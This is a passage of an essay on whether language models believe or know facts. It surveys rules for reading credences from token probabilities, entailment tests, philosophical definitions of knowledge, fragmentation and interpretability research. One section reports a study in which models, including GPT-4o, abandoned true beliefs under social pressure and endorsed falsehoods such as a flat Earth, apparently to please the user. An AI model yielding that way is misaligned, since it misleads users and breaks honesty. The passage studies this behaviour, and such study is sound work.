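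Suppose a model is asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to other words of agreement such as "sure", 0.15 to "No" and its equivalents, 0.12 to "probably", 0.05 to "unsure", and 0.08 to unrelated words such as "triangle". These numbers are invented to illustrate how three rules for calculating the model's credence would differ.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
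|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Yes" alone | 0.50 |
| Additive | all words of agreement | 0.60 |
| Normalised | agreement divided by agreement plus denial | 0.80 |

The simple rule arbitrarily favours one word of agreement over the others. The additive rule fixes this, but the credences for and against the proposition add up to only 0.75, because some of the probability goes to unrelated words. The normalised rule removes those words, but also removes "probably" and "unsure", which express real attitudes to the proposition. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to put them back. "Probably" already expresses a degree of confidence, and the model also assigns the word a probability, so a rule that included it would have to combine the two into one number.

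A model can also give the same answer different probabilities when the question is reworded, for example from "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Any rule that uses only one wording needs a reason to prefer it. Averaging over many wordings would avoid that choice, but someone would have to decide which questions mean the same thing, just as someone had to group the answers.

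Asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers doesn't help much, because the counts depend on the user's settings. One of these is the temperature, a number by which the program divides each token's score before converting the scores into probabilities. If two answers have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of 0.94 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.67 at a temperature of 2. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, usually 1, is a reasonable choice, but they see no established reason why the resulting counts should match a credence.

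Millière and Buckner call this an intractable "bridging problem". Keeling and Street are more cautious. They say it is at best unclear what a successful rule would be, and they find it plausible that models have credences.

People present a similar problem. Someone who is 80% sure that Fincher directed the film may say "I think so" every time she is asked, rather than "yes" 80% of the time and "no" the rest. Her choice of words is a poor measure of her confidence, but we don't conclude that she has no degree of confidence. The bridging problem is a strong objection to inferring credences from token probabilities. It is a weak objection to describing models as storing propositions, since a model could store a fact, as an atlas does, without storing any degree of confidence in it.

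### Deriving entailment from text

So far the grouping has come from outside the distribution. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen asked whether it could be derived from the distribution itself. They studied entailment, where x entails y if y is true in every possible state of the world where x is true. If we could calculate entailment from string probabilities, we could also tell which sentences express the same proposition, because they entail each other.

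Their first proof relies on very simple speakers. Each speaker has a set of beliefs, w, and chooses at random among the n(w) things that can be said truthfully given those beliefs, with stopping counted as one of them. The training text comes from many speakers, and every possible set of beliefs has some chance of occurring. The language model is ideal, so its probabilities match those of the text exactly. Under these assumptions,

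x entails y if and only if p(xy) = p(xx)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and p(xx) is the probability that it begins with x written twice.

A speaker with beliefs w says x twice only if she believes x, and she then chooses x each time with probability 1/n(w). So p(xx) is the sum of p(w)/n(w)² over every set of beliefs w on which x is true, where p(w) is how common those beliefs are. The sum for p(xy) is the same, except that it leaves out any set on which y is false. Every term is positive, so the two sums are equal exactly when no set is left out, which means that y is true wherever x is.

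Suppose a third of speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one and a third that he has two. The only sentences are "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". A speaker who believes John has two cats can truthfully say "John has a cat", say "John has two cats" or stop, each with a probability of 1/3. The probability of "John has two cats" followed by itself is then 1/3 × 1/9 = 0.037. The probability of "John has two cats" followed by "John has a cat" is the same, so "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". The reverse does not hold, because the probability of "John has a cat" followed by itself is 0.120, while the probability of "John has a cat" followed by "John has two cats" is only 0.037.

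Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The second proof uses speakers who follow principles of conversation described by the philosopher Paul Grice: they try to be informative while keeping their words short. A sentence becomes more probable the more new information it gives and less probable the more it costs to say. With $ standing for the end of a text, the test becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

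If x entails y, then saying y after x tells the listener nothing new, and neither does repeating y. In both cases, the probability of saying y relative to the probability of stopping depends only on the effort of saying y, so the two ratios are equal.

A real corpus would rarely contain enough text to apply the test by counting strings. Merrill and colleagues estimate that comparing four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the number in GPT-3's training text, and that comparing ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A neural network might estimate the missing probabilities, but people so rarely say the same sentence twice in a row that training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate.

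They also prove a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice's principles. An ideal distribution determines every relation of meaning as long as any difference in meaning changes the probability of some text. The proof doesn't show how to find the relation, and perhaps no program could calculate it.

### The test on real models

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the second test on models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families, using pairs of ordinary English sentences. They scored each pair by taking the logarithm of the left-hand ratio and subtracting the logarithm of the right-hand one. In theory, the score should be near zero when x entails y and higher when it doesn't.

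The score separated the two groups better than chance on the general datasets, but only after the researchers reversed its sign, because sentences that followed from the previous one tended to be more probable than the theory allows. Models that were better at predicting text generally separated the groups better. The original sign worked better only for some special cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

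The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, for example to explain or summarise. The researchers searched several kinds of text for sentences that the preceding five already entailed. The rates ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. They estimated that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000.

The models' probabilities therefore contain some information about entailment. But researchers used human-labelled examples to determine whether a higher or lower score indicated entailment. An entailed sentence also tends to share its topic and many words with the sentence before it, which could raise its probability even if the model isn't sensitive to entailment. The researchers controlled for length, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

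### When meaning depends on context

*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) studies strong transparency, a condition that makes meaning easier to learn from text. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same meaning in every context where it can occur. Simple logical notation has this property, since "T and F" is false wherever it appears.

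Researchers trained small networks from scratch on 819 million statements that one logical formula equals another, such as (T and F) = (F or F). The networks never saw a formula set equal to plain T or F. The researchers then used a probe to predict from a network's activations whether two new formulas had the same truth value. The probe was 98.8% accurate for a left-to-right network, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers changed the language so that writing "not T" in one place could reverse the meaning of T in another, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

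A masked network did much worse under the same probe, scoring 50.1% even on the transparent language. But it filled in missing truth values correctly 95.4% of the time, and its accuracy on that task dropped to 50.4% after the change to the language.

Success also depended on the training text. Without statements of the form a = a, the probe could extract nothing useful from the left-to-right network's activations, and its accuracy was about 50%. Adding those statements raised accuracy to 92.7%, and including the reverse of each equation raised it to 98.8%. Such statements seem to carry no information, like the sentences that Ma and colleagues used against the reversal curse. Ordinary text doesn't systematically include them.

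English isn't strongly transparent. Lois Lane may believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, although they are the same person. Swapping the names can therefore turn a true sentence about her beliefs into a false one. If the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts, swapping two names that always have the same meaning could never do this. At least one part of the sentence must therefore have a meaning that varies with context.

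Wu and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 XL and BERT-large represent when two sentences that use different expressions for the same thing are equivalent. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent, but "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not, because she may not know they are the same person. They joined sentences of both kinds with "and" so that a probe couldn't succeed just by detecting the verb "wants". The probe scored 50.4% on GPT-2 and 51.0% on BERT, about chance. These results are weak evidence about current models, because BERT dates from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019, and the probe was given only a summary of each sentence's activations.

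The difficulty affects any attempt to group strings by meaning. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" may count as the same answer to "Who stopped the train?" but not to "Whom does Lois admire?" A fixed dictionary of equivalent strings is therefore not enough, because the grouping also has to depend on the question.

### Can one description be derived from the other?

The two descriptions are compatible as accounts of what a model writes. Given the string probabilities and a rule for which strings mean the same in a given context, we can add up the probabilities to get a distribution over meanings. This describes the model's answers in terms of propositions, but the bridging problem prevents us from treating the result as a set of beliefs. We also can't recover the string probabilities from the distribution over meanings, because a total of 0.9 for Paris could come from strings with probabilities of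 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 or from many other splits.

The theorems suggest that an ideal distribution could even supply the rule. But they are about the people who wrote the text, whose beliefs and habits are reflected in which sentences occur together. With enough text, a table of string counts would pass the same test for short sentences, though it stores only strings and their counts. So being able to extract propositions from a model's distribution is not evidence that the model stores them.

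The disagreement is about how a model stores facts, which its distribution over strings does not determine. The program described earlier turns one table of countries and their neighbours into sentences in several languages. A second program, with a separate entry for each wording in each language, could give exactly the same probabilities, and all of these methods would recover the same propositions from both. Their outputs would differ only after someone corrected an entry, because the second program would change its answer for only one wording in one language.

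## What would it take for a model to know a fact?

A program could store a fact once, or only as a separate entry for every wording. Whether it knows the fact in either case depends on what knowing requires. Calderon and colleagues used a practical rule that counts a model as knowing a fact if it usually answers four open questions about it correctly. Philosophers have proposed other conditions, such as having good reasons for a belief or also believing what follows from it.

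### Five definitions of knowledge

Fierro and colleagues adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. Four of them build on belief. In the paper's sense, a model believes a proposition if it has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives. For "The capital of Germany is", the model must have much more confidence in Berlin than in Hamburg or Munich.

The philosopher Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge is simply true belief, but also that no belief stands alone. Fierro and colleagues turn this into a stronger kind of belief, which they write as belief⁺. A model believes⁺ p if:

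1. it believes p,
2. it believes every q that follows from p, and
3. it believes no q that implies that p is false.

A model knows p if it believes⁺ p and p is true. Belief⁺ is extremely demanding, since anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. A weaker definition, based on J. L. Austin, requires only that the model probably gets p and its relevant consequences right.

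If knowledge is justified true belief, as many philosophers have held, the model needs high confidence in a true proposition and some justification for it, such as a training text that states it or a correct chain of reasoning. The consequences don't matter. Under a definition based on Linda Zagzebski's work, truthfulness alone must motivate the belief, which rules out lucky guesses.

The fifth definition draws on Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge can't be broken down into belief plus something else. In Fierro and colleagues' version, a model knows p if its "knowledge bank" includes p. The bank seems to come more from Jerry Fodor's image of a box of stored propositions than from Williamson.

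To compare the definitions, Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B, a small chat model, whether platypuses are mammals. It generated the claims that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two claims imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model fails the test for belief⁺. It passes the test for justified belief because it could generate a step-by-step explanation of which mammalian features platypuses have and lack. It also passes Austin's test because the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is nearly always true.

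### One right answer and one wrong answer

Suppose a model names Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but can't name Pfeiffer's son. Whether it knows that she is his mother depends on which definition we use.

| Definition | Does the model know that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother? |
|---|---|
| True belief⁺ | No, if failing to name her son means that it doesn't believe Cruise is her son |
| Justified true belief | Yes, if a text or a chain of reasoning supports its answer |
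| Belief from intellectual virtue | Yes, if it recalled the name because it aims at the truth |
| Belief that makes correct predictions | Only if it gets enough of the other relevant questions right |
| Knowledge bank | Unclear until someone finds the bank |

The answer for belief⁺ depends on how the researcher asks about the son. Fierro and colleagues tested the consequences of a belief with yes-or-no questions, such as whether platypuses have hair or fur. The matching question here, "Is Tom Cruise Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", contains both names, so a model that can't produce "Tom Cruise" might still say yes. Whether the model meets the strictest definition could therefore depend on the question format.

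The definition of belief has a similar problem. If the answers to "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" express the same proposition, the model's confidence in it is high when Pfeiffer is compared with other possible mothers and low when Cruise is compared with other possible sons. The definition would have to specify which part of the proposition can vary.

The virtue definition is hard to test, because no one has settled what a language model's motives are. Fierro and colleagues mention research that rules out some guesses by removing the critical part of the question and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. A model that answered "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" even without Cruise's name would fail this check. Under the knowledge bank definition, one could say that a model knows whatever it asserts, but what it knows would then depend on the question.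 Fierro and colleagues recommend against using the definition this way.

They also asked 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists, how far they agreed with each definition.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
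| Belief that makes correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Knowledge bank | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |

The two most popular definitions don't require a model to believe what follows from a fact, so failing to name Pfeiffer's son needn't count against the model. But this isn't good evidence that the respondents think consequences are irrelevant, because Fierro and colleagues left the condition about consequences out of the survey to keep it short. They suspect that some philosophers rejected the true belief definition because it lacked that condition.

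When asked whether language models know anything now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no. More people in both groups, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, accepted that models could know things in theory.

### What belief requires

Most of these definitions need an account of belief, and high confidence alone is a weak one. The main philosophical theories disagree about how much belief depends on behaviour and how much on what is inside the believer. *AI Wellbeing* quotes a leading statement of each theory.

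Robert Stalnaker, a dispositionalist, holds that people believe that P if they tend to act in ways that would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Suppose a model has a desire, or something that plays that role, to answer correctly. If it answers "Berlin" to one wording of a question about Germany's capital and "Hamburg" to another, it has only some of the dispositions that go with believing that Berlin is the capital. Stalnaker's statement doesn't specify how many such failures would mean that the model lacks the belief. Eric Schwitzgebel treats such mixtures as borderline cases of belief. He also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences among those that make up a belief, so a model that lacked them would be a borderline believer at best.

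Interpretationists explain belief in terms of what an observer would attribute to a system. Daniel Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". For Donald Davidson, what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. An interpreter who credits the model with the belief that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother will predict that it can name her son, and will be wrong every time. The interpreter could put a single odd answer down to a misunderstanding, as we do with people, but repeated failure calls for a more complicated description of the model.

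Fodor's theory sets conditions on internal states. A psychological theory posits beliefs, he writes, if it posits states that can be true or false, that have causal powers, and that largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. Such a state could cause the answer "Berlin" and yet have no effect when the question is worded differently, so one wrong answer doesn't show that the state is missing. But behaviour is still relevant to the third condition, because one everyday generalisation is that people who believe something and want to tell us can usually do so when we ask. A supposed belief that affects the answer to only one form of question violates this generalisation rather badly.

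*AI Wellbeing* concludes that some AI systems satisfy all three theories, including Fodor's. Its examples are "language agents", programs that keep a file of sentences about their observations and feed the relevant ones back to a language model. These sentences can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does. This doesn't carry over to facts in a model's weights, which no one can read just by opening a file. The difference matters in the Cruise case, because the model could probably answer both questions if the agent's file contained "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and the program put that sentence in the prompt.

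*Are language models rational?* warns against inferring belief from apparent knowledge. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know which animals passed. Beliefs also have truth as their standard, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The paper argues that training on text alone may not give a model's internal states this standard, but that fine-tuning can if human raters reward truthful replies. Two models might then store the same facts even if only one of them has beliefs. One could object that raters can reward only what seems true to them, so the standard is their approval rather than truth.

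### Taking ordinary descriptions at face value

People who have never read any philosophy of mind readily say that ChatGPT knows the capital of France. Most writers on whether language models have minds discuss one mental capacity at a time, but *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are an exception. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs, desires and knowledge.

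They start from simple observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers a question about the capital of France. They then add assumptions about how mental states are connected, for example that answering a question requires understanding it and having beliefs about its subject. On these assumptions, a system that answers questions has beliefs. They reject the suggestion that such descriptions are loose talk or pretence. They also deny that studying a network's mechanisms can help us discover its mental states.

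Much of Cappelen and Dever's case consists of replies to sceptics. Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the step from "ChatGPT predicts text" to "ChatGPT just predicts text". They point out that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but no one would conclude from this that he is nothing more than a basketball player. A sceptic could add the premise that text prediction fully explains what the model does. Cappelen and Dever reply that the sceptic has conceded the point if "what the model does" includes understanding and answering questions, and has assumed the conclusion if it doesn't.

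They also describe a "performance–existence fallacy", the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a mental capacity is absent. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but no one concludes that they have no thoughts. This is a good reply to the argument that the reversal curse shows models have no beliefs at all. It is less helpful for deciding whether a model has a particular belief. If a child can't name Pfeiffer's son, that is some evidence that the child doesn't know who he is, whatever else the child knows.

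Ordinary descriptions also conflict in this case. An observer would naturally say that the model knows who Cruise's mother is but doesn't know who Pfeiffer's son is. On some accounts of propositions, both descriptions concern the same fact, so taking them at face value doesn't tell us whether the model believes that fact.

### Information for one task and not another

The two descriptions conflict only if a mind either has a piece of information or lacks it. Philosophers who defend fragmentation reject this assumption and hold that a mind keeps information in parts, each available for some tasks and not others.

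Elga and Rayo (2019) adapt an example from David Lewis in *Fragmentation and information access*. When Andy walks to Leicester Square, he treats Charing Cross Road as running east to west. When he goes by train, he treats it as running north to south. It would be misleading to say only that he believes one or the other, or that he is unsure, because he acts confidently each time.

Their character Jack is closer to the Cruise case. Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks how he knows her, he immediately replies that she's the person in 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't remember her name. Elga and Rayo compare this to a telephone book sorted by name. Computer hackers in the early 1980s prized "reverse phone books", which contained the same listings sorted by number.

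They argue that describing Jack's state of mind requires saying which information he can use for which purpose. They do this with an access table, which lists situations and the information available in each. Lin and colleagues' experiments on invented people provide enough results to fill one in for a language model.

| The model has to | Facts learned name first | Facts learned description first |
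|---|---|---|
| give the description when it has the name | Can usually do so | Can rarely do so |
| give the name when it has the description | Can almost never do so | Can usually do so |
| pick the right name from four when it has the description | Can usually do so | Does about as well as chance |

The two patterns are nearly opposite, so saying that the model "partly knows" both kinds of fact would be true but would hide the difference. Elga and Rayo make the same point about two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men from line-ups but describes a beardless man to a sketch artist, and the other does the reverse. Both are confused about whether the criminal had a beard, but we would make different predictions about them.

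Another of their examples is the puzzle of whether any English word ends in the letters "mt". The answer is "dreamt", and the few other words that fit, such as "undreamt", are built from the same word. Anyone who can spell "dreamt" has the information needed to find the answer, but many people take a while to do so. Someone might object that these people learn a new fact when they find it. Elga and Rayo reply that a person who heard beforehand that "dreamt" ends in "mt" might well have thought, "I knew that already."

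The puzzle's solver has to work something out from the spelling of a word, whereas Jack only has to remember a name. The puzzle is more like a result from Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models could name a person's birth month but had great difficulty saying directly whether the month was odd or even. Both the solver and the models do better once they have produced the word.

Fragmentation alone doesn't settle whether Jack, or a language model, believes the fact. Lewis tentatively suggested that people know something if any compartment of their mind knows it, and Stalnaker relied on a similar principle for belief. By that standard, a model that can name Cruise's mother knows that she is Pfeiffer. Elga and Rayo find this too simple. They would credit someone with a belief only if the access table predicts enough of what people ordinarily expect of a person with that belief. People surely expect such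 a person to be able to name Pfeiffer's son, but they expect other things too.

An access table can have too many rows. If every wording of every question had its own row, the table would just list the model's response to each string, which is close to the string description. Elga and Rayo want rows that are narrow enough to capture the subject's behaviour but broad enough to show a pattern. In the experiments with invented people, a few broad rows capture most of the results, because the direction of the question mattered far more than its wording. Even so, the models need more than the single row per fact that the proposition description would require.

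The tables don't specify what is inside the model. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with book buyers who want fast delivery and don't care whether the seller had the book in stock or printed it on demand. This attitude is reasonable for predicting behaviour, but nominalists and realists disagree about whether the fact was already stored in the model or is produced when the model is prompted.

Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a fragmented mind as a family of credence functions, each tied to a particular kind of choice. They argue that rationality often requires people to unify their minds further by thinking things through. Models may do something similar when they write out their thinking before answering, since this nearly closed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions.

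### Forward and backward recall in people

Jack is invented, but people do find it harder to recall some things backwards. Berglund and colleagues cite five studies of this effect and say it is unclear how it relates to the reversal curse. Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning* (2023) lists the studies, and one title refers to the "same retrieval order" in both directions, while another refers to "different retrieval processes".

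These studies mostly concern working memory, which holds a short list, such as a row of digits, long enough to repeat it. A list that someone has just heard is more like text in a model's prompt than a fact in its weights. GPT-3 models could reverse an invented fact almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, so they showed little of the difficulty that these studies would lead us to expect. But *Anchor function* (2024) describes a small network trained on arbitrary tokens that did consistently better on a forward task than a backward one, even though the tokens it needed were in its input.

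Reciting a poem from memory is a better comparison for facts in the weights. *Anchor function* reports that in a test with 20 poems, GPT-4 could give the next line 95% of the time but the previous line only 5% of the time. The paper compares this to people, who also usually find the next line easier, but it gives no human score.

The order of a poem's lines is a fact about the text, and people learn it by reciting the lines in order, so someone who can't recall the previous line hasn't failed to understand anything. When people learn who someone's mother is, they can usually name the mother given the child and the child given the mother, even if one takes longer. Zhu and colleagues traced models' failures on facts about families to the order of the names in the training text, so models seem to recall these facts more the way people recall poems.

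The comparison would be fairer if researchers taught people invented facts in one order and tested them in the other order after a delay. People would probably do worse on the reverse questions, but it would be very surprising if they gave the right name no more often than a random one, as Berglund's models did.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Dennett's test is whether crediting a system with beliefs helps us predict what it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this into an experiment by testing whether a single number, standing for a model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

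The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. Models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Nine models answered 16 prompts for each case. In three of the prompts, they estimated how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a rating. In the other 13, they made a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

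Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another offered a bet that won two points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. A third made it twice as bad to miss a real case as to raise a false alarm. Someone who cared only about the expected result would need the same degree of belief to act in all three.

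Smolin and Wilder write z for the degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. For a decision to act or not, they assume that

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The numbers α and β are fixed for each prompt, and β is always positive, so a stronger belief always makes action more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 2.77 and β is 4. The model will then act 6% of the time when z is 0.2, half the time when z is one third, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5.

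The researchers estimated z for new cases from one group of answers and used it to predict the other group. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time (chance is 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. For the most capable models, the probability the model stated when asked had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined.

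The degree of belief weaker models needed before acting also varied with the framing, and they often needed a stronger belief before they would bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even a model with inconsistent thresholds can have something like a degree of belief but convert it into answers unreliably.

This is considerable support for treating capable models as believers in Dennett's sense. It also avoids part of the bridging problem, because the estimate doesn't depend on the token probabilities for one arbitrary wording. It is much weaker evidence for a single internal state, because all 16 prompts describe the same patient. Sixteen separate mechanisms, each responding to the patient's age and test results, could also produce answers that rise and fall together. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their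 results and still deny that models have beliefs.

The experiment also tests judgement more than memory, because the prompt gives the details of the patient or the game and the model has to weigh them. Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about each case several times and state a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A degree of belief that depends so much on what the model has just written is unlikely to be a single value stored in the weights. Testing whether a model knows a fact such as who someone's mother is would need a separate experiment, with reworded and reversed questions instead of bets.

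### Giving way under pressure

A model can also change its answer because a user argues with it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models protect beliefs that many others depend on. They chose five propositions: the Earth is round, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid, not Barcelona, is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

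Each conversation began with a false statement, such as "The Earth is flat", which the model rejected. The researchers then applied pressure without offering evidence for the statement. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model trained on text can't really know anything, criticised its style of argument, and used its earlier concessions against it. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or suspended judgement, but not if it merely became less certain.

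Every model gave way to some kind of appeal or argument. The older ones typically did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship worked on all eight. Some of the newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals but gave way after longer arguments about whether they could know anything. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the models treated these propositions as claims to defend with reasons, and withdrew them when they ran out of replies. They also expect people to keep such beliefs even when they can't answer an argument, but they didn't test any people.

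The design makes failure easy to find. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model gave way in any run. A model that gave way in 10% of runs would fail 41% of the time under this rule, if the runs were independent. The paper reports no failure rates, and it is inconsistent about whether a conversation ended once the model gave way.

It is also unclear whether the models' final statements express beliefs. After one long exchange about trust, GPT-4o wrote that the Earth is flat and described the sun circling "like a lamp across the ceiling of a vast room". This could reflect a changed belief, but it reads more like a story told to please the user. The researchers excluded answers that were openly presented as hypothetical, but the remaining answers could still include unstated pretence.

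None of this shows that the models had failed to store the shape of the Earth, because they stated it correctly at the start of each new conversation and the weights that produced that answer didn't change during the argument. Sokol and colleagues propose checking whether the internal representation of the proposition changes when a model is argued out of its answer. If it doesn't, the model still has the fact stored, even though its answer no longer matches it.

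## When does an internal state represent a proposition?

Sokol and colleagues want to check whether a model's representation of a proposition changes when a user argues it out of its answer. To do that, researchers would first have to say which internal state is the representation and why it counts as one. Machine learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a representation if it correlates with some feature of the input, but the realist reading requires more than correlation.

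### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner find that theories of representation have converged on two conditions. An internal state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits the content.

A representation must be able to be wrong, and these conditions don't explain how. A certain state of a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. The usual solution is that the state represents what it has the function of responding to. It gets this function from a history of selection, which is evolution for a frog and training for a language model.

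Researchers have mostly tested these conditions on grammar, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Testing them on a stored fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, is harder.

The difficulty starts with information. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give two definitions of carrying information. On Fred Dretske's, a state carries the information that p if, given suitable background conditions,

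P(p | state) = 1

Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable:

P(p | state) > P(p)

Paris is the capital of France whatever state the network is in, so P(p) is 1. Every state therefore passes the first test, and none can pass the second. Grammatical number doesn't raise this problem, because subjects are singular in some sentences and plural in others.

Researchers could record a model's activations on the names of many countries and fit a probe that maps each country to its capital, leaving France out. If the probe then picked Paris for France, the activations would carry information about which city goes with which country. The set would have to include countries such as Australia and Turkey, where the capital isn't the largest city, because otherwise the probe might have learned to find each country's best-known city.

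To test whether the model uses the state, researchers would alter it so that the probe read Lyon instead of Paris. The model should then name Lyon as the capital of France but still name Paris as its largest city. If both answers changed, the researchers would have altered a general link between France and Paris. The realist reading also requires the model to name Lyon when the question is worded differently, and to answer France when asked which country has Lyon as its capital.

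The test for error requires a wrong answer, so suppose that one wording makes the model say "Lyon" instead of "Paris", much as one wording in Fierro's example produced "Hamburg" for Germany. Millière and Buckner describe the procedure for singular and plural. If the probe reads the wrong value, and correcting the state also corrects the answer, the model had probably misrepresented the feature. If the probe still reads Paris, the state was right and the mistake arose between the state and the output. A nominalist would instead expect the state to have no effect under that wording, whatever value the researchers give it.

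All of this assumes that the state has the function of tracking the capital of France. An opponent could object that training gave it only the function of predicting the next word. Millière and Buckner report the reply, also made in the debate about belief, that fine-tuning rewards factual accuracy. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that next-word training can also give the state the function of tracking facts, because tracking the world helps a model predict text.

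Both arguments cover some facts better than others. Human raters have probably never rewarded a model for knowing who played bass in Love and Money, so the state for that fact would have to get its function from a general mechanism for recalling facts. A model that stored every wording separately might have no such mechanism.

### Why the concepts are not enough

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes finding a model's concepts from finding its propositions. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Similarly, "Paris", "capital" and "France" could all be active when a model reads the true sentence "Paris is the capital of France" or the false sentences "Paris is not the capital of France" and "France is the capital of Paris". To represent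 one of these propositions rather than another, the model has to combine the concepts in the right roles and keep track of any "not".

Researchers have had more success with concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of units, nearly all of which are zero at any moment. One applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, with about 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed to have a meaning that people could recognise. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and when researchers amplified this unit, the model kept mentioning the bridge.

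The Golden Gate Bridge unit meets the information and use criteria fairly well, though other bridges can also activate it. But it represents an object, which can't be true or false, rather than a proposition. Chalmers allows that some units may stand for whole propositions but rules out a unit for every proposition. Simple arithmetic supports him, since a thousand subjects, a hundred relations and a thousand objects already give 100 million possible propositions, about three times the number of units.

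A model must therefore build most propositions by combining concepts. Chalmers describes a method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt for detecting such combinations. When a model has read that Greg lives in Italy and Carla lives in Peru, the active concepts are the same as they would be if Greg and Carla had swapped countries. The method uses one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to check which name and country have matching values in a particular part of the activation space. It produces a list of statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

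This is good evidence that models can represent something with the structure of a proposition. But Greg's address was in the prompt. A model might correctly combine concepts from a prompt and still store its facts about France separately for each wording.

### Propositional interpretability

Chalmers proposes a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would explain a system's mechanisms and behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. The programme's long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a second system would take the computational facts about a model, and perhaps facts about its surroundings, and list the model's attitudes over time. A log of a chess game might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move.

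A complete log of beliefs may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which makes the number of beliefs infinite. A realist therefore can't require a separate stored state for every proposition. The state for p would also have to count as the state for "p or q".

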